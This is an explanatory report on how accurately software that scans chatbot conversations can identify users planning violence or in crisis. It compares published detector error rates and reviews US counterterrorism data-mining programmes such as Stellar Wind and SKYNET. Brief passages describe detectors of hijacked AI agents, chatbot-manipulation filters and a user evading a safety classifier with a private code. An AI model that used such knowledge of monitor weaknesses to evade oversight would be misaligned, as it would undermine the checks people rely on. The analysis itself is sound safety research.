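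**Rule-breakers.** Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans doesn't separate violence from other violations. A company can also change the base rate of rule-breaking by rewriting its rules. That makes rule-breaking a convenient target for a company that wants to report high precision, but a poor measure of how much violence the company prevents.

The choice of target can matter more than the quality of the software. If the software in the worked example kept its likelihood ratio of 900 for every target, its precision would be between 0.0015% and 0.013% for future mass attackers, and between 1.3% and 57% for people in a violent crisis. In practice the ratio would differ between targets, because software that recognises despair and rage should be better at finding people in crisis than at identifying the very few who will attack.

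### Messages, conversations, accounts and people

How common a target is depends heavily on whether you count users or messages. In OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania, about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs, but only 0.01% of messages did. One message can be enough to count a user, even if the rest of their messages are unrelated. If the affected users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows signs. If they send more, the proportion is lower.

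The delusion study is a more extreme example. All 19 participants reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, but the researchers confirmed suicidal thoughts in only 69 of 391,562 messages, or about 1 in 5,700. The larger figure includes the chatbots' replies, and the researchers' strict cut-off probably missed some messages with suicidal thoughts. Even so, a program that judged each message separately would have had few chances to notice that these users were in danger.

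A single conversation can also be too small a unit, because some warning signs emerge only across several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says ChatGPT now uses "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that OpenAI keeps for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests on harm to others, the update improved the rate of safe responses by 16% within single long conversations and by 52% across several conversations. These tests measured ChatGPT's replies, not the flags that reviewers see, but flagging software probably also misses warning signs spread across conversations.

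Accounts correspond more closely to people, but not exactly. The Tumbler Ridge user had two accounts, which software that scores accounts would treat as two users. A family may share one account, and the software might combine their messages into something that looks alarming.

Official totals may use another unit. OpenAI says in its child safety reporting for 2025 that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that when the company takes several actions on one item, such as removing it and closing the account, it counts each action. If OpenAI counts police referrals in a similar way, the 200 or more it made between July and September involved fewer people than referrals.

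### A week, a year or a lifetime

OpenAI's 0.15% refers to one week. The yearly figure is also 0.15% if the same people are in crisis every week, but 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if every week brings entirely new people. Among 1.2 billion users, that is 1.8 million or 94 million people. The true figure must be between these, and OpenAI could find it by counting how many of the users it identifies one week reappear the next.

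For mass attackers, a shorter time window makes the target rarer. If there are 20 attacks a year in the United States, one person in 17 million commits one in a given year, and about one in 880 million does in a given week. A company looking for imminent attacks is therefore looking for far fewer people than one looking for anyone who might eventually attack. But it gets stronger evidence, because someone days away from an attack has more reason to write about places, times and weapons.

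Whether a past flag was correct also depends on the window. The Tumbler Ridge user carried out a mass attack about eight months after OpenAI flagged and banned her. That flag counts as correct with a one-year window but as a false positive with a 30-day window. If a company publishes precision without stating the window, readers can't tell how it would count such a case.

User numbers also change during the window. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, and OpenAI had passed 1 billion active users by the end of July, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). More people must have used ChatGPT at some point in the year than in any single week. This changes the estimates far less than the uncertainty about planners does.

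### Why a prevented attack is hard to verify

As in Zhou's case, a prevented attack and a false positive can leave the same record, which distorts any measure of precision. Suppose that 10 of 100 referred users would have attacked, and that the police stop eight but two attack anyway. Counting only completed attacks gives a precision of 2%, when it is really 10%, and the measured figure drops further if the police prevent more of the attacks.

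Counting arrests has the opposite fault. If the police arrest 60 of the 100 for making threats and the company describes each arrest as a disrupted plot, the precision appears to be 60%. The FBI is more careful in its latest active-shooter report, which has a new section on "potentially averted" incidents. WaterISAC writes that tips likely prevented an attack in several of these cases. That may well be right, but each case requires a judgement about what the suspect would have done.

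It is easier to check what the person had already done when the police arrived. Buying a gun, visiting the target or setting a date is good evidence of planning, though people abandon even advanced plans. But this standard can make a correct early warning look like a false positive, since the police may arrive before a real planner has done anything but write.

Missed cases are even harder to count, because companies do not follow up on users the software never flagged. They may not know a problem exists until they look for it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or distress, and the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were happening.

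At least one of the 20 attackers in 2025 on Schildkraut and colleagues' list, the attacker in the Florida State University shooting, used ChatGPT heavily. Attackers without a known account, such as those who never use a chatbot or who write under a false name, are missing from the company's data. Recall calculated only from attackers whose accounts the company can identify will probably be too high, because careful planners are harder to identify.

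Even people who read the same text disagree about it. In the delusion study, the researchers' agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the language model that labelled most of the messages was 0.57. Both figures cover the study's 28 categories, including simple ones such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Deciding from a transcript whether someone has a real plan to kill is surely harder than applying many of those categories.

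### What sampling and follow-up could measure

A random sample would work well for the more common targets. If trained staff at OpenAI read the conversations of 100,000 randomly chosen users from one week, and 0.15% of those users were in a violent crisis, the staff would find about 150 cases. Sampling error would put the estimate between about 0.13% and 0.17%. If two people labeled each case separately, OpenAI could also report how often they disagreed. It could use the same sample to measure how common rule-breaking is.

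If only one user in a million is planning violence, staff who read the conversations of 100,000 randomly chosen users would most likely find no planners. That would show only that planners are probably rarer than about 1 in 33,000. The company could learn more by reading more of the conversations that its software had scored just below the threshold for a flag. Suppose it read the conversations of 10,000 users chosen at random from the million unflagged users with the highest scores, and found three planners. It would estimate that the software had missed 300 among that million, although the true number could easily be anywhere from 60 to 900. It would still learn nothing about planners with low scores.

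For mass attackers, starting with the attacks makes more sense. After each one, the police could ask the main companies whether the attacker had an account and whether software had flagged it. If half of the 34 active shooters the FBI counted for 2025 had used ChatGPT, OpenAI would have 17 cases. If its software had flagged nine of them before the attacks, recall among these users would be 53%, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 28% to 77%. Several years of data, or figures pooled across companies, would narrow that range.

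An independent body could also follow users whom reviewers had flagged and then referred, banned or dismissed. After a year, it could check court records for violent crimes and threats and publish the totals, without telling the police who the dismissed users were. The results would be incomplete, because many accounts aren't under a real name and many threats never reach a court, but they would still show whether reviewers are dismissing the right people.

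A company could in principle find out how many attacks referrals prevent by reporting only a random half of the credible threats, but no company could justify leaving the other half unreported. A trial is much easier to defend for users in crisis who show no sign of a plan. A company could randomly vary which kind of help ChatGPT offers them first, then measure how many accept it and how many are still writing about violence a month later.

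## How well software tells planning from fiction, anger and research

Scanning software has to judge what people mean from what they type. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested four systems on violence towards others. All four caught more than 90% of the violent cases, but they flagged between 0.5% and 47% of the other cases. The worked example with a billion users assumed a false positive rate of 0.1%. For half of its flags to be right, that rate would have to be below one in a million.

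### Word lists, known images and written policies

The simplest detector is a list of words or phrases. It runs fast and needs little computing power, but a match doesn't show who is speaking or why. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tests a phrase-matching system built to detect people trying to manipulate chatbots. It wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%) from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Role-play, creative writing and ordinary questions about AI triggered false flags. A list of violent words would probably do worse, since people often write "kill" and "shoot" without meaning any harm.

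Finding known images of child abuse by hash-matching is much easier than finding planned violence in conversations, because the software only looks for copies of specific images. A reviewer can confirm a match by looking at the image, regardless of who uploaded it or why. But a planner and a novelist can write the same sentence, and a reviewer who rereads it may not be able to tell which of them wrote it. A company's success at finding known images is therefore poor evidence that it can find people planning violence.

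Classifiers learn from examples instead. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which staff write a policy, label thousands of texts according to it, and train a classifier on the labeled texts. The classifier is not given the policy. It learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of texts, and the company has to retrain it when the policy changes.

OpenAI released the gpt-oss-safeguard models for other developers to use. The models take a written policy and a conversation as input and return a verdict on whether the policy applies, along with the reasoning. If a model keeps flagging song lyrics, the company using it can add a line about them to the policy.

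OpenAI uses a similar internal tool called Safety Reasoner. Running it on everything would cost too much, so for subjects such as biology and self-harm, a small classifier with high recall first picks out the relevant text for Safety Reasoner to examine. OpenAI may well use this arrangement for violence too.

These models often disagree with human experts about how a policy applies. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the human labels under all of them. Safety Reasoner was correct 52.2% of the time, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model 46.3%. Both did better on a public set of labelled texts from 2022, with an F1 score of about 83%. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.) These results are more than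 a year old, and newer models probably do better. OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented material, so it isn't a reliable explanation of a flag.

Good policies are also hard to write. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering. One of the policies it published there covers violent role-play. The developer of an app for teenagers may reasonably want to catch such role-play, but a search for people planning violence should ignore it, so a company can't use the same policy for both.

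### How much of the conversation the software sees

Some systems judge each message along with the few before it, and others read the whole conversation. OpenAI's safety summaries carry notes from one conversation to the next. OpenAI reports that the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. A mistaken note could make harmless questions in a later conversation look suspicious. OpenAI has not published a false positive rate for the summaries.

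It is unclear how well software handles warning signs that are spread out. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested six chatbots on conversations written with mental health support workers, in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks and mentions five signs of distress. When the user gave all five signs in one message, four of the chatbots met the support workers' standards in 26–59% of conversations. When the user spread the signs over 21 turns, that fell to 3–6%. Two Claude models did better, at 68–97% and 59–87%.

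The study covered depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, and it measured the chatbots' replies. A program built only to detect danger might detect more than a chatbot that is also helping with dinner. Still, the results are a reason to distrust tests in which the user states the danger outright. Real conversations can also be far longer than 21 turns. The longest in the study of 19 people with delusions had 5,067 messages.

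### Violent intent in 19 people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* is unusually useful because its conversations were real and people checked every message the software labelled as violent.

The researchers looked for messages in which a user explicitly threatens, plans or wants to commit physical violence against someone, now or in the future. They excluded past intentions, metaphors, games, fiction, role-play, violence against the chatbot, and pasted text addressed to somebody else. But they counted violence that some cultures accept, such as spanking a child, so a label could be correct even if the message had nothing to do with an attack.

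A language model read each message along with the three before it and scored it from 0 to 10, and only scores of 9 or 10 counted. The model labelled 133 messages as violent, and two researchers confirmed 82 of them, a precision of 61.7%. For suicidal thoughts, the same method had a precision of 85.2%. Violence may be harder to label because people joke about it, write stories about it and act it out with chatbots. The researchers revised the model's instructions many times to help it tell role-play from sincere statements.

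An earlier check had given better results. The researchers compared the model's labels with the majority view of three people on ten messages it had labelled as violent and ten random ones. The model was right about eight of the labelled messages and all of the random ones. The kappa was 0.80, about the same as the 0.79 among the three people. But with only ten labelled messages, the true precision could easily be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and the precision in the full count was much lower than 80%. The check also gives almost no information about recall, because violent messages were so rare that ten random messages would hardly ever include one.

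The model's false positive rate was nonetheless very low. It wrongly labelled 51 messages. If users wrote about half of the 391,562 messages in the logs, that is one false positive per 3,800 user messages, or about 0.03%. This is lower than the 0.1% in the worked example, but it is a rate per message. Participants wrote an average of about 10,000 messages each, so the model still made about 2.7 false labels per person.

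These figures come from just 19 participants, only about two of whom wrote more than four violent messages, so the 61.7% mostly reflects the model's performance on messages from a handful of people. All 19 had shown signs of delusions, and the researchers left out logs in languages other than English. They recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to label.

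### Tests of systems built to find people in danger

Before large language models, researchers rarely tried to detect threats to life automatically. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) found only a few earlier studies, several of them on threats in Urdu. These earlier studies used older classifiers and are now mainly of historical interest.

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tests a filter from the health company Verily on 1,800 messages, about 120 of which involved violence towards others. The filter missed one of these and wrongly flagged eight other messages. Two competing filters wrongly flagged 269 and 784. Verily's filter had a precision of 93.7%, but about one test message in 15 involved violence, a far higher share than in ordinary use.

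In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a system from another health company, Sword Health, on 662 conversations. A quick classifier reads each message along with everything before it. If it detects danger, a second model reasons about the message and tries to rule out hyperbole, metaphors and past events. For harm to others, the system had a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 7%. It also flagged 15% of the conversations psychologists had judged safe. These mistakes apparently all concerned harm to others, since the system never wrongly labelled a conversation as self-harm. Longer conversations did not reduce its accuracy, although the group of longest conversations began at only 19 turns. A language model played the users, and its violent characters may have been more explicit than real people.

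The evidence from real traffic is better for suicide and self-harm. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where some of them work. A language model judged each conversation four times. Clinicians who didn't know its verdicts read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six, along with five others, so its precision was 54.5%. With only six real cases, its true recall could be as low as 54%.

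The table shows what these error rates would imply if one case in a million were real, as in the worked example. The comparison is rough because some tests counted messages and others counted conversations.

| System | Target | Recall | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio (about) | Precision at one in a million (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | Violence towards others | 99% | 0.5% | 210 | 0.02% |
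| First competing filter | Violence towards others | 92% | 16% | 6 | 0.0006% |
| Second competing filter | Violence towards others | 100% | 47% | 2 | 0.0002% |
| Areias and colleagues | Harm to others | 92% | 7% | 13 | 0.001% |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Suicide and self-harm | 100% | 0.8% | 120 | 0.01% |

The comparison is harsh in one way, because these systems look for people in crisis, who are much more common than planners. If between one user in 67,000 and one in 670 is in a violent crisis, as estimated above, the precision of Verily's filter would be between 0.3% and 24%. The upper end could be good enough for showing a helpline number. The comparison is also too generous, because the recall figures measure how often the software catches violent text. A planner who never writes anything violent doesn't count as a miss.

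People also write about danger in ways that no test includes. One Ash user invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to doing it. Ash's safety classifier did not trigger when the user later wrote only in the code.

Results from Ash also show how much the threshold matters. In September 2025, Slingshot counted a conversation as flagged if the model judged it risky at least once in four tries, which gave 576 flags in 10,000 conversations. In December it required three out of four, and got 224. Clinicians read the flagged conversations that Ash's own classifier had missed and found no risk in 84% of them in September and 49% in December.

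### Hard negatives

A harmless case that looks like a real one is called a **hard negative**. Chatbots attract many of them:

- A crime novelist asks how long the police would take to reach a rural school.
- Someone playing a spy game asks how to kill everyone in an embassy without setting off the alarm.
- A woman pastes in her former partner's threats and asks whether she should take them seriously.
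- A journalist asks what several mass shooters had in common and how they chose their targets.
- A man who has just lost his job writes that he wants to kill his manager.

More context should settle some of these cases, because the game has a name and the novelist probably mentions characters and chapters. But if the software ignores anything that looks like fiction, someone planning violence can pretend to be writing a novel. When the woman pastes in threats, the software has to work out who wrote them. Areias and colleagues created their violent users by rewriting people's stories from the point of view of the person who wants to do harm, which shows how close a victim's account can be to an attacker's. The man who lost his job may be the hardest case, because he may not know whether he means it.

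Role-play also causes false positives. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models on 465 harmless conversations between people and AI companions. The best model wrongly flagged 3% of them and the worst 90%. Some models labelled a role-played scene as physical aggression.

A test that leaves out hard negatives, the harmless cases that closely resemble real ones, makes a detector look better than it is. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured this in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, which tested software that looks for AI agents an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUC of 0.88 and wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases and 39% of hard negatives. If 2% of all cases were real takeovers, its precision would be 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives.

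Abbasi and colleagues also examined eleven published evaluations and found that real cases made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. Precision measured on such samples is a very poor guide to precision when real cases are rare.

Hard negatives could have a similar effect on a chatbot company. In the worked example, the software wrongly flagged about a million of a billion users. Suppose that 0.1% rate came from a test on ordinary conversations. If another 1% of users write about violence for harmless reasons and the software flags 10% of them, that would add another million false flags and cut precision by about half.

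Harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones are hard to collect in large enough numbers to measure well how much they raise the false positive rate. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 2.7% on ordinary conversations and 6.6% on harmless conversations that resembled scams. The second figure comes from five mistakes in 76 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8% to 14.5%.

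A detector can also learn the quirks of its test data. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one collection of cases and found that they did no better than chance on another. Some had been almost perfect on the first collection, apparently because they had learned how its creators generated the text, so near-perfect scores on invented conversations call for caution. A language model trained on neither collection did much better, with an AUC of 0.93, though most of its alerts would still have been false if 2% of cases were real.

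### How many harmless cases a test needs

None of these tests was large enough to demonstrate a false positive rate of one in a million, even if the software had achieved it. By the statistical **rule of three**, if a detector makes no mistakes on n harmless cases, its actual false positive rate is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Verily's test included about 1,680 messages that did not involve violence towards others. If the filter had wrongly flagged none of them, the test would only have shown that the rate was below about 0.18%.

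The next table applies the rule to the worked example, with one planner per million users and a recall of 90%.

| Target precision | Highest false positive rate allowed (about) | Harmless users needed, with no false flags (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 11,000 | 34,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 120,000 | 370,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.1 million | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

A single false flag increases the number of users needed by about 60%.

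University researchers can't easily get conversations from 3 million people, but OpenAI already has them. It could run the software on a random sample and have staff read only the flagged conversations, since an unflagged one can't be a false positive. Even without that reading, the share of users flagged would put an upper limit on the false positive rate. If the software flagged 200 of 3.3 million users, the rate would be at most about 1 in 16,500. OpenAI could publish this share without revealing how the software works.

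Labelling mistakes make very low false positive rates harder to prove. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many of a safety classifier's apparent false positives were texts that arguably deserved a flag, although the test's creators had labelled them safe. Suppose people wrongly label 30 conversations as harmless in a sample of 3.3 million. A perfect detector would flag all 30, and its measured false positive rate would be about ten times the highest rate that allows a precision of 50%. Developers can correct such labels, but they have an interest in correcting the ones that count against them, so somebody independent should do it.

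For violence, there may be no correct label to check the software against. The psychologists who labelled the conversations for Areias and colleagues agreed fairly well about whole conversations (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well about individual turns (0.60). They were judging only whether the text showed a risk, and the text may not reveal whether the writer had a plan.

### Languages, dialects and diagnoses

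False positives may also fall unevenly on people who speak different languages or have different diagnoses, but the evidence is thin, especially for violence.

*Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) shows that models can err in either direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged 15% of harmless comments, and 21% when given more context. GPT-4.1 rarely flagged harmless comments but missed 42% of the toxic ones. A company using a model like the first would put speakers of these languages under more needless suspicion, while one using a model like the second would miss more of their threats. Both models are now old, and detecting abusive comments is a different task from detecting planned violence.

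OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on general knowledge in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85% of questions correctly in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't measure how well the model classifies text, but a model that understands Yoruba less well will probably also miss more jokes and figures of speech in it. Dialects and slang could cause the same problem within one language, since the same phrase may be a threat in one town and a friendly insult in another. Published error rates for detecting violent intent in different dialects are hard to find.

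Some mental health conditions could also lead to more false flags. Peart and colleagues cite an American survey in which men reported more anger attacks, risk-taking and substance misuse than women, and argue that the usual criteria for depression give such symptoms less weight. A depressed man might therefore write things that look threatening when he mainly needs treatment. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of hurting someone they love. A mother with this condition might describe the same violent image to a chatbot every night because it terrifies her. Software that treats repetition and detail as signs of planning would be especially likely to flag her.

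Software could make the opposite mistake with people who have psychosis. A message about killing people who have imprisoned a sentient AI sounds like science fiction, but one participant in the delusion study believed something very close to this and meant it. Software that learned to dismiss strange stories as fiction could miss people like him.

Companies could check for such differences with fairly small samples. If software wrongly flags 5% of people with obsessive thoughts, 300 conversations from consenting patients would produce about 15 false flags, whereas proving a rate of one in a million takes millions of users. Clinicians could help collect similar samples for other conditions, and native speakers could help with languages and dialects.

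## What counterterrorism data mining achieved

Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government has searched a whole population's phone calls, emails and other records for terrorists. A search of that size and length can reveal things that a test on a few hundred conversations can't. Official reviewers have seen the classified results of several programmes, so outsiders know more about what those searches achieved than about the results of any chatbot company's search.

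### Patterns and links

**Pattern-based** search looks for people who behave like terrorists. For example, software might pick out everyone who took flying lessons and then paid cash for a one-way ticket. **Link-based** search, also called subject-based search, starts from a known suspect and looks for people connected to him, such as the owners of the phones he calls.

Starting from a suspect raises the base rate. Suppose one person in a million is a terrorist, but one in 100 of a known terrorist's phone contacts is. Software with a likelihood ratio of 900, as in the worked example, would have a precision of 0.09% if it screened everybody and about 90% if it screened only the contacts. This is a strong argument for starting from known suspects, as Jonas and Harper recommended.

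The advantage shrinks quickly as the search moves away from the suspect. If every phone contacts 100 others and no contacts overlap, one suspect leads to 100 phones in one step, 10,000 in two and a million in three. Almost all of those million people have nothing to do with the suspect. Link-based search also can't find an attacker who has no contact with any known suspect.

### Total Information Awareness

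DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Total Information Awareness in 2002. John Poindexter, who led the work, argued that terrorists have to make transactions to plan an attack and that these leave a detectable signature. His programme would have looked for patterns in visa applications, car rentals and purchases of airline tickets and chemicals, according to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). Officers would then have used ordinary methods to investigate the people behind a suspicious pattern.

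Counterterrorism data mining was modeled on the 2001 plot. Some of the hijackers had taken flying lessons without showing interest in takeoff or landing. They had bought one-way tickets late and with cash, had received deposits from abroad, and had phone records that connected them. Each of these actions was legal, and together they looked damning only after the attacks. Software built to look for these signs might have detected a similar plot, but it would have had little chance of detecting a man building a bomb in a rented garage.

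Nobody found out, because Congress banned spending on the programme in 2003, early in a research project that EPIC, a privacy group, says was planned to last five years. The ban exempted analysis tools listed in a classified annex, which agencies could use for military operations abroad and for intelligence work conducted overseas or against non-US citizens. Much of the research moved to a group that mainly serves the NSA, under new project names but often the same contracts. Congress also left alone a similar $64 million programme that employed some of the same researchers, according to an Associated Press report carried by CBS News.

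So the closure only moved the work out of public view, but it did end DARPA's research on privacy protection, including an idea called selective revelation. An analyst would query private records through a barrier that returned only a general answer, and would learn names only with further authorisation. A chatbot company could do something similar by showing reviewers a flagged passage without the user's name, and releasing more only if the passage justified it. But the National Research Council warned that no such system can expose only terrorists' records. No profile is accurate enough, so analysts will always examine some innocent people's records too.

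### The Stellar Wind tips

Stellar Wind, which began in October 2001, produced results that reviewers could count. President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept, without a court order, international calls and emails in which it believed one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group. The NSA also collected records of who had phoned or emailed whom. It sent tips from both sources to the FBI.

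The inspectors general of the Justice and Defense departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009) reviewed the programme in a classified report. The government released the report with redactions in 2015, after The New York Times sued for it.

In early 2006, the FBI tried to count how many tips had made a significant contribution to finding terrorists or terrorist activity in the United States. A tip qualified if it led agents to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected terrorist or recruit an informant who could report on terrorists. In a sample of tips from October 2001 to December 2005, 1.2% qualified, or about one in 83. A second study, of tips from August 2004 to January 2006, found none that qualified.

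The studies may have covered different kinds of tip. The second covered only tips from wiretapping, according to *Report shows doubts about value of NSA* in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. If so, its results would be discouraging for anyone who expects the content of conversations to produce better tips, because wiretaps record what people say.

The 1.2% is only a rough measure of precision. An informant isn't necessarily a terrorist, and the FBI might have found some of the people without the tip. A tip about a real terrorist would also count as useless if agents failed to identify the person. Still, the figure is about 13 times the 0.09% in the worked example, which seems low for an intelligence agency that could start from known suspects.

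Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, told the inspectors general that a low share of useful tips was not enough reason to dismiss a programme. He thought the FBI had to follow every lead to prevent another attack. Many of his officials agreed that the mere possibility of a connection to terrorism made a tip worth checking, even though most tips turned out to have no such connection. This view is reasonable if each check is quick and harms nobody.

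The checks caused problems, though. Some agents complained that the tips gave too little detail about the foreigners the NSA suspected, and managers in field offices complained that the programme's special status kept them from ranking its tips against their other leads. The stream of weak tips also led the Justice Department to create a new type of investigation, called an assessment, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

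Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the programme began, defended it on other grounds, saying it had helped to establish that terrorist cells were not embedded in the United States to the extent officials had feared. Finding no cells is informative only if the search would probably have found any that existed. Suppose officials thought there was a 50% chance of a hidden cell. If the search would catch 90% of such cells, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 9%. If it would catch only 20% of them, the chance is still about 44%. No published figure shows which case is closer to the truth.

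Hayden also told the Senate that the programme would almost certainly have identified and located two of the 2001 hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. He may be right, but US authorities already knew both men were al-Qaeda associates, so ordinary detective work could also have found them.

The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that Stellar Wind had some value but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The CIA's inspector general could not reach a conclusion, because the CIA had not routinely recorded whether the programme's reports helped. A CIA deputy director had said that the reports were rarely the sole basis for a success but often played a supporting role, which is plausible but almost impossible to check without records.

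### The National Research Council's verdict

By 2008, the National Research Council had found little evidence that agencies had effectively evaluated their automated searches for terrorists. It called fully automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Most unusual behaviour has an innocent explanation, so software that flags anything odd would produce more false leads than investigators could check.

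Like Schneier, the council thought data mining suited fraud detection far better than counterterrorism. It pointed out that a bank soon learns whether a suspicious payment was fraudulent and can correct its software, whereas counterterrorism agencies rarely get such confirmation.

The National Research Council was more hopeful about searching for known patterns, such as the preparations for a past attack. It reasoned that terrorists who learned to avoid a pattern would have to switch to untried methods, which would put them at a disadvantage. But it thought a match should only prompt further inquiry, and that no one should be arrested or searched because of a data-mining result alone.

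It also described a useful test, in which developers build a large database of invented people, add records modelled on those of the 2001 hijackers, and see whether the software finds them. Passing would be a minimum requirement, since the next plot may look different. A chatbot company could run a version of this test by hiding the conversations of known attackers among a million ordinary ones. The company would have to keep those attackers' conversations out of the training data, or the software would recognise them.

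### SKYNET and 55 million phones

Four years later, NSA analysts tried a large pattern-based search in Pakistan for people who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces their slides, dated June 2012. The analysts had the phones of seven known couriers, and they scored about 55 million mobile phones by how closely each owner's behaviour resembled the couriers'. They deliberately ignored which phones had contacted a known courier.

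The software compared 80 features of each phone's records. One was how many different masts the phone had connected to, which mattered because couriers travelled more than most people.

The analysts first averaged the couriers' behaviour and looked for phones close to the average. To catch half of the couriers, this method had to flag 20% of all other phones, which would be 11 million. They then used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees that each sort phones through a series of yes-or-no questions. This cut the false positive rate to 0.18% while still catching half of the couriers.

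Finally, they added more phones to the training data. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile phones mentioned in them that had interesting travel patterns. The false positive rate fell to 0.008%.

Across 55 million phones, a false positive rate of 0.18% means about 99,000 false positives, a figure also given in Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* A rate of 0.008% means about 4,400. The number of couriers is not public, so the next table covers three possibilities.

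| Couriers among the 55 million (assumed) | Couriers flagged | Precision at 0.18% (about) | Precision at 0.008% (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |

At a false positive rate of 0.008%, the likelihood ratio is 6,250, about seven times the figure in the worked example. It comes from records that contain none of the owners' words. If software that scans chatbot conversations had the same ratio, and one user in a million were a planner, about 0.6% of the users it flagged would be planners.

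The figure is doubtful because it rests on small counts. With only seven couriers, the threshold that catches half of them depends on the score of a single phone. Catching four of seven is compatible with a true recall of about 18% to 90%. The false positive rate of 0.008% represents just eight phones in a test on 100,000. Sampling error in that count alone would put the number of false positives in Pakistan between about 1,900 and 8,700.

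Using 80 features makes the small number of couriers a bigger problem. If each feature were a coin toss, unrelated to being a courier, all seven couriers would match on a given feature one time in 64. On average, they would all match on about one of the 80 features by chance. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci, 2020) warns that such accidental patterns make software perform well on its training data and badly on new data.

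Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, quoted in Popular Science, objected that a test is worthless if it uses the same records as the training. The analysts avoided this problem for the couriers by hiding each one in turn, training the software on the other six and checking whether it could find the hidden one. It is unclear whether they also kept training and test records separate for the random phones they treated as harmless. If the software had been trained on the test phones, it would wrongly flag a larger share of other phones than the test showed.

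The hidden courier was also easy to find if he worked with the other six and travelled the same roads. A courier for a different group might behave differently.

The analysts' one check on the full population was to count how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones the NSA had already selected for surveillance. The count was five at first, and 21 after the analysts added phones from intelligence reports to the training data. Picking 500 phones at random would have given an average of 0.64, so 21 looks like a 33-fold improvement. But some of the added phones may have been under surveillance themselves, in which case the software was partly finding its own training examples. The random average also implies that the NSA was watching roughly 70,000 phones in Pakistan, and most of their owners are very unlikely to have been couriers.

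The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to an Al Jazeera journalist. He was already in a US terrorism database, so the analysts may have seen this as a success. But a reporter who covers militants is an obvious hard negative, because he travels to the same places as a courier and may meet some of the same people.

Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that SKYNET selected targets alone, and more likely that analysts combined its results with other intelligence. The people it flagged therefore did not necessarily become targets for drone strikes. The analysts called their results preliminary. Whether the programme ever led anyone to an unknown courier is not public.

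### Phone records in bulk

Bulk collection of Americans' phone records could be tested more fairly, because the NSA used it for years and reviewers could examine the classified results. It began under Stellar Wind and continued under court orders from May 2006. The programme was meant to reveal communications among known and unknown terrorism suspects, according to an official summary reproduced in barnoldlaw's *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014). It was therefore a link-based search, although it required everybody's records.

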